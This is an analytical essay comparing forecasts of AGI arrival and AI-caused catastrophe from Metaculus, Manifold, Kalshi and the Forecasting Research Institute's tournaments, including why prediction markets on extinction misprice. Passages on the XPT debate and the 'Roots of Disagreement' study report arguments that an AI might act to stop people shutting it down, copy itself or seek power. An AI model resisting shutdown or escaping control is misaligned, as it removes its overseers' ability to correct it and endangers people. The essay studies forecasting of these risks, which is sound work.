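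The XPT had replaced Metaculus's robotics test with learning the video game Montezuma's Revenge in 100 hours of play. That is probably easier for an AI, so the change should have made the XPT's dates earlier and can't explain why they were later. Both XPT medians are imprecise, because only about 33 superforecasters and 24 experts answered.

Metaculus's users choose which questions to answer, and 80,000 Hours suspects that those who answer this one are unusually interested in AI. The XPT results fit that idea, because its nine AI specialists also gave 2046, much closer to Metaculus than to the superforecasters. This doesn't show who was biased, because people who expect AI soon are more likely to take an interest in it, but those who follow it closely may also be right to expect it soon.

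In its written reasons, one team said the main difference was between "projecting from very recent trends" and taking the long view that people have been making optimistic predictions about AI for some 75 years. Other teams disagreed about whether larger models and more computing power would be enough to reach general AI without a new breakthrough. The first team also cited Metaculus's forecast as a reason for earlier dates, so the sources aren't independent of each other.

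FRI's choice of experts for LEAP seems to matter less than one might expect. In the first three surveys, it compared the panel's four professional groups with each other on each question. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. In 2022 the superforecasters' median date for general AI was 14 years later than the experts', but on LEAP's definition it is now three years earlier.

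### What a market price adds

Manifold's main market resolves to the year in which an AI can pass a "high quality, adversarial Turing test". One of its two suggested models is the test in a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. In October 2025, Metaculus's forecasters gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass that test before 2030 (Barnett, 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?*). This is hard to reconcile with Manifold's date of 2046.

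The history of Manifold's market makes 2046 look even less like a considered forecast. The expected year was 2031 in April 2025, 2036 in March 2026 and 2046 by May, even though Metaculus's date for general AI got earlier that spring. A few traders probably moved Manifold's price, and others didn't think it worth their mana to move it back.

Manifold also has a copy of Metaculus's question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, with the same criteria. It has shown an expected year of 2036, but only 23 people had traded in it. An expected year is an average, and a small chance of a very late date raises an average more than it raises a median. A trader could therefore agree completely with Metaculus's forecasters and still bet on a year well after 2030. Manifold's dates have not always been later. *Forecasting AGI*, a comparison of the two sites, found that Manifold gave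 about an even chance of general AI before 2028 when Metaculus's median was mid-2030.

Distant contracts also tie up traders' money for years, which can distort their prices. Suppose a contract settles in five years, money elsewhere earns 4% a year, and everyone agrees that the event has a 5% chance. A NO share will pay 95 cents on average in five years, so it is worth 78 cents today. YES and NO prices add up to a dollar, so YES can stay at 22% without anybody profiting by correcting it. For the same reason, the price can be as low as 78% for an event with a 95% chance, and anywhere from 41% to 59% for an event with a 50% chance.

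An exchange can remove much of this effect by paying interest on open positions, as Kalshi has done. Manifold's traders face a similar effect because they could be using their mana in markets that settle next week.

Kalshi's prices are hard to use as AGI forecasts because its market only requires a company to state explicitly that it has achieved AGI ("AGI-like" or "near-AGI" doesn't count). The prices imply a 64% chance that the first such announcement will come by the end of 2028, but only a 2% chance that it will come in 2030. Those odds would be strange for a scientific breakthrough, but they make more sense as a forecast of marketing, since a firm that wants to claim AGI will probably do so soon.

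### How Metaculus's date has moved

In 2020 the median was about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. The later figures come from Hadshar, Metaculus' question page, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), and the Longterm Wiki's copies of that page from February and March 2026.

| Reading | Median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | – |
| October 2022 | 2040 | – |
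| December 2024 | January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | – |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | – |
| July 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The Metaculus date moved later by three years between February 2025 and February 2026, and most of that shift had reversed by July. Some of these moves may only reflect changes in who was forecasting, rather than changes of mind about AI. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the number of forecasters rose from 1,437 to 1,499. Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight, so if none of the earlier forecasters had updated, the 62 newcomers would have had 56% of the weight. Old forecasts also stay in for a long time. By default, the limit is 10% of a question's lifetime, which is about 18 years for a question that runs from 2020 to 2199.

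LEAP can distinguish changes of mind from changes in who is on its panel by comparing answers from the same people over time. In both 2025 and 2026, the same 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

Metaculus's date for weakly general AI has moved later since 2023. The Decoder reported that year that forecasters expected it in January 2026, down from October 2042 about a year earlier. By December 2024 the median was December 2026, and it is now September 2027. AI has kept improving in that time, so forecasters probably moved the date because they doubt that anyone will soon test one system on the whole list of tasks, which includes exploring every room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

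### Forecasts that have met events

The XPT's forecasters underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute has published the probabilities that each group gave in 2022 to four results that later came about:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
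| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Anyone who underestimated large language models would probably have made all four of these mistakes, so they are not independent. But they are relevant to the AGI dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast faster gains on benchmarks. If the superforecasters gave late dates in 2022 partly because they expected slow progress in the short run, that part of their reasoning was wrong.

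LEAP's forecasters answered three years later and were also too cautious. Only 23% of its experts expected AI to master FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI scored 94% in September 2026. LEAP's superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

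AI has also solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how independent mathematicians verified the proof by computer the next day.

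In 2025, LEAP's experts gave a 20.4% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030, and its superforecasters gave 20.5%. That July, Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31%. Seventeen forecasters on Metaculus gave 26.5% to a stricter version, which required the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The sources hardly differed, and it isn't very surprising when an event with a 20% to 31% chance happens.

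LEAP's rules for resolving the question make its forecast look worse than it was. The Clay Institute has to accept the solution, which it can't do until at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, gave a 2% chance for 2027 because of this rule. He will almost certainly score well on that forecast, even though AI solved the problems in 2026. For 2030 he said 40%, partly because the head of Google DeepMind had said his company might be a year and a half from a solution. The wait matters much less for 2040, but the median expert still gave only a 60% chance by then.

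Metaculus did worse on the Riemann hypothesis itself. In November 2025, forecasters gave a 38% chance of yes on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). On a related question, 21 forecasters had a median date of December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the date was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and was 2035 just before the announcement. He adds that many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, so their real opinion was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but nowhere near 2026.

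LEAP's forecasts of AI software skills show most clearly where the late AGI dates come from. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the longest software tasks that an AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how many hours the tasks take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when LEAP's survey opened in April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

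The median expert didn't expect eight hours until 2030. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months, while going from there to eight hours by mid-2030 means doubling about every three years, so the experts were predicting a sharp slowdown. The superforecasters' date of 2028 implies a milder slowdown, which fits their slightly earlier date for AGI.

Faster progress on tests doesn't settle the matter, however. Todd points out that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect no large effects on economic growth or employment by now. LEAP defines AGI in terms of doing people's jobs better than they do at a tolerable cost, and benchmarks may be a poor guide to that. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. It says he thinks so because he puts less weight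 on benchmarks, not because he expects slower gains on them.

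## Why do they give different odds of an AI catastrophe?

The superforecasters in FRI's XPT put the chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2100 at 0.38%, the AI experts put it at 3%, and the price on Manifold has been 14%. Superforecasters and experts disagree somewhat about when very capable AI will arrive, but much more about what it would do. A separate problem with the Manifold price is that nobody could collect winnings from a bet on human extinction.

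### What the XPT's forecasters thought

The XPT asked about two AI disasters. In a catastrophe, AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. In an extinction, it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. Hadshar gives these medians, which date from October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT:

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
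| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts here are only the 30 or so who specialised in AI. FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* also gives medians of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, but those are for extinction from any cause.

The superforecasters expected general AI later than the experts did, which explains only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human labour or had changed the world as profoundly. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts were still six times as worried, compared with nine times before. (The survey didn't say that AI had to be the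 cause, so the comparison is slightly loose.)

In their written reasons, the doubters argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and humans would defend themselves. Others replied that an AI could use engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, might act first to stop people from shutting it down, and would need to succeed only once. Knowledge of AI can't fully explain who took which side, because people who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks.

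Few participants changed their minds after four months of argument, even though FRI paid for persuasive reasons. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they had little fear of being proved wrong about the distant future. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

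Participants who commented on FRI's announcement gave more ordinary reasons. One said that replies often took over a week, by which time he had forgotten the discussion. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

### Eight weeks with the other side

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed, and reported the result in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The "concerned" group was eleven experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

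Both groups forecast the chance of an "existential catastrophe" caused by AI by 2100, meaning extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Persuasion accounts for only part of this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the attention that AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. The 20% doesn't represent the views of AI experts in general, because FRI recruited these experts for being worried.

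The participants then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would worry them. If nobody found such abilities, the concerned group would be reassured, because AI would have improved for years without becoming dangerous in this way. FRI calculated that the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

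FRI gives an example of how much the answer to a good question might change each side's forecast. A concerned person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, and thinks a reassuring result is 20% likely, would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. A sceptic who starts at 1%, and thinks an alarming result is 20% likely, would rise to 3.4% if it happened and fall to 0.4% if it didn't. Even the concerned person's lower estimate would be above the sceptic's higher one.

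The two sides also found mostly different questions informative. The concerned group would have learned most from questions about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and the sceptics from questions about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Neither side would have learned much from AI's effects on the economy in the next few years, though people often argue about them.

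Both sides were about 90% sure that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, but they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned group had in mind the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

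The two groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being.

### If AI speeds up AI research

METR and FRI found a similar pattern in a 2025 pilot study with 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. They asked whether AI progress would triple in speed, with some two-year period before 2029 matching the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured progress by "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When participants assumed that AI could beat human researchers at month-long open-ended projects, the expert median was 20.5% and the superforecaster median 18%, so the assumption removed most of the disagreement.

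Experts and superforecasters agreed much less about the consequences. For four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, the experts' median probabilities were all above 18% and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. When asked to suppose that progress had sped up threefold, or even tenfold, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions and so remained far apart. Experts generally thought a threefold speed-up would mean that general AI had arrived. Superforecasters were split on that, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme events.

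So few people took part that one or two different recruits could have changed these medians a lot. METR says its experts weren't representative of the field, and only one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science.

### Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket

The Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) uses the XPT's definition of extinction and had a forecast of 2% in October 2025. Other questions differ in the event, the cause or the deadline. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) covers extinction from any cause. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) has a deadline that depends on when AGI arrives. James Dillard's Manifold market is about AI wiping out humanity before 2100.

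| Source | Date | Event | Cause | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts | October 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | AI | 2100 | 3% |
| FRI's sceptics | May 2023 | Extinction or lasting collapse | AI | 2100 | 0.12% |
| FRI's concerned group | May 2023 | Extinction or lasting collapse | AI | 2100 | 20% |
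| Metaculus (76 forecasters) | October 2025 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | AI | 2100 | 2% |
| Metaculus (1,700 forecasters) | November 2025 | Extinction | Any | 2100 | 1% |
| Metaculus (168 forecasters) | Mid-2026 | Extinction | Any | Five years after AGI | 1% |
| Manifold (814 traders) | June 2026 | AI wipes out humanity | AI | 2100 | 14% |

Metaculus forecasts put the risk from AI alone at about twice the risk from all causes together. Only the AI question counts outcomes that leave a few thousand survivors, but that can hardly explain a doubling. Rounding and the different crowds answering each question probably explain more of it. The 1% forecast covers only the five years after AGI, so it isn't an estimate of AI risk this century. Someone who thinks AI will take decades to become dangerous could give 1% for those five years and a much higher figure for 2100.

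Multiplying several Metaculus forecasts from 2025 gives an estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018) asks about a fall within any five years, and forecasters gave it a 35% chance. They also gave a 27% chance that a global catastrophe, if there was one, would be due to AI. Together, these imply about a 9.5% chance of an AI catastrophe, much closer to the forecast of the XPT's AI experts (12%) than to that of its superforecasters (2.13%). Metaculus forecasters gave an AI catastrophe a 22% chance of killing at least 95% of people, which implies about a 2.1% chance of a catastrophe that severe. Different people answered each question, so these estimates are rough.

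*Some global catastrophic risk estimates* lists the now-retired Metaculus Prediction's September 2023 figures of 6.16% for an AI catastrophe and 3.39% for one that killed at least 95% of people within 25 years. Both had roughly doubled since June 2022. A revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) still attributes about 3% to AI in March 2026.

Manifold's prices have been inconsistent too. One commenter noticed that a market on human extinction from any cause was trading below one on extinction by AI. Polymarket doesn't seem to have a market on human extinction by AI. It opened one on a nuclear detonation but removed it within hours, after nearly $1 million of trading, according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026*.

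### Bets that nobody can collect

Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI wipes out humanity by 2100, and a trader thinks this is 20% likely. A YES share on an ordinary event with those odds would be worth 20 cents to her, but this one is worth nothing because she will be dead if it pays. She should therefore be willing to sell a YES share for 5 cents. If humanity survives, she keeps the 5 cents, and if it doesn't, she never has to pay the dollar. Her expected gain is 0.8 × 5 = 4 cents, whereas she would expect to lose 15 cents by selling at that price on the ordinary event. Even a trader who thinks extinction is 90% likely should sell for 5 cents.

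Buyers have no payout to look forward to, so the price would fall almost to zero if selling cost nothing. But a trader who sells a YES share at 5 cents has to put up the other 95 cents and leave it there until 2100. If money elsewhere earns 4% a year, a dollar paid in 2100 is worth about 6 cents today, so unless the exchange pays interest, she shouldn't sell for less than about 94 cents. Sellers therefore have little reason to correct a price that is too high. The trader could still buy YES shares and resell them if other people became more worried, but then she would be forecasting their opinions.

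The pseudonymous Scrooge McDuck, in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, concludes that Manifold's extinction markets behave more like opinion polls, and the 14% figure is best read as a poll result. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that people trade tickets to refuges instead, because a place in a shelter would be valuable in a disaster. *Futarchy, xrisks and near misses* objects that people are irrational about such risks and that markets can do little to correct this.

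Metaculus's points have the same flaw, because the scoring rule rewards honesty only if Metaculus can score both outcomes. If humanity survives, a forecaster who honestly gave a 20% chance of extinction gets a Baseline score of 68, and one who gave 0.1% gets 99.9. The second forecaster would lose about 900 points if humanity went extinct, but nobody would be alive to score the forecast.

It isn't clear that many people act on this. In the comments on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, one user argued that forecasters will almost certainly be dead by 2100 or have stopped caring about points. Another put their chance of still caring about the points at about one in 10,000. The temptation is stronger on the question about the five years after AGI, which is due to close in 2036.

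FRI's intersubjective scoring avoids the problem, because forecasters can collect their rewards within months, but it measures how well they know other people's opinions. The XPT's best scorers did give lower risks of AI extinction by 2100. The median was 0.088% for the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% for the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. The superforecasters scored better than the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a small community and often discuss forecasts together. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

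### Superforecasters or experts?

Superforecasters have proven records, and their practice with small probabilities may matter a great deal here. In a survey of the public, FRI found that asking for odds rather than percentages made estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower. An FRI employee expected the effect to be weaker among the XPT's participants, but FRI hadn't tested this.

Superforecasters also like to start from base rates, the frequency of similar events in the past. For AI, the base rate depends heavily on which events count as similar. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects estimates of the share of species that die out because a far more intelligent one has appeared, which range from 0 to 67%. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 6.69% and their weighted geometric mean is 0.524%, a bigger difference than the one between the XPT's experts and superforecasters.

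The experts know the subject better than the superforecasters and underestimated AI progress by less. That is a good reason to trust them more on how soon powerful AI will arrive, but weaker evidence about whether it would kill people. The experts were also an unusual group, since about 42% of those in the XPT had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a separate survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. This may be because learning about the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to learn about them.

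Short-run accuracy doesn't show which group to trust. On the 38 XPT questions that have resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks, and none was statistically significant. Many of those questions were about energy or weapons rather than AI, so a link could still appear when more questions resolve in 2030. Forecasters can also have a good record without giving a low estimate. A commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that Metaculus and Samotsvety, a team of forecasters, had both done very well in Astral Codex Ten's contests and were both more worried about AI than the average superforecaster.

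The two groups disagreed less about what to do than about the odds. When FRI asked the XPT's participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent human extinction, both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to reducing the risk from AI. One of the sceptics in the 22-person study wrote that policymakers should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance.
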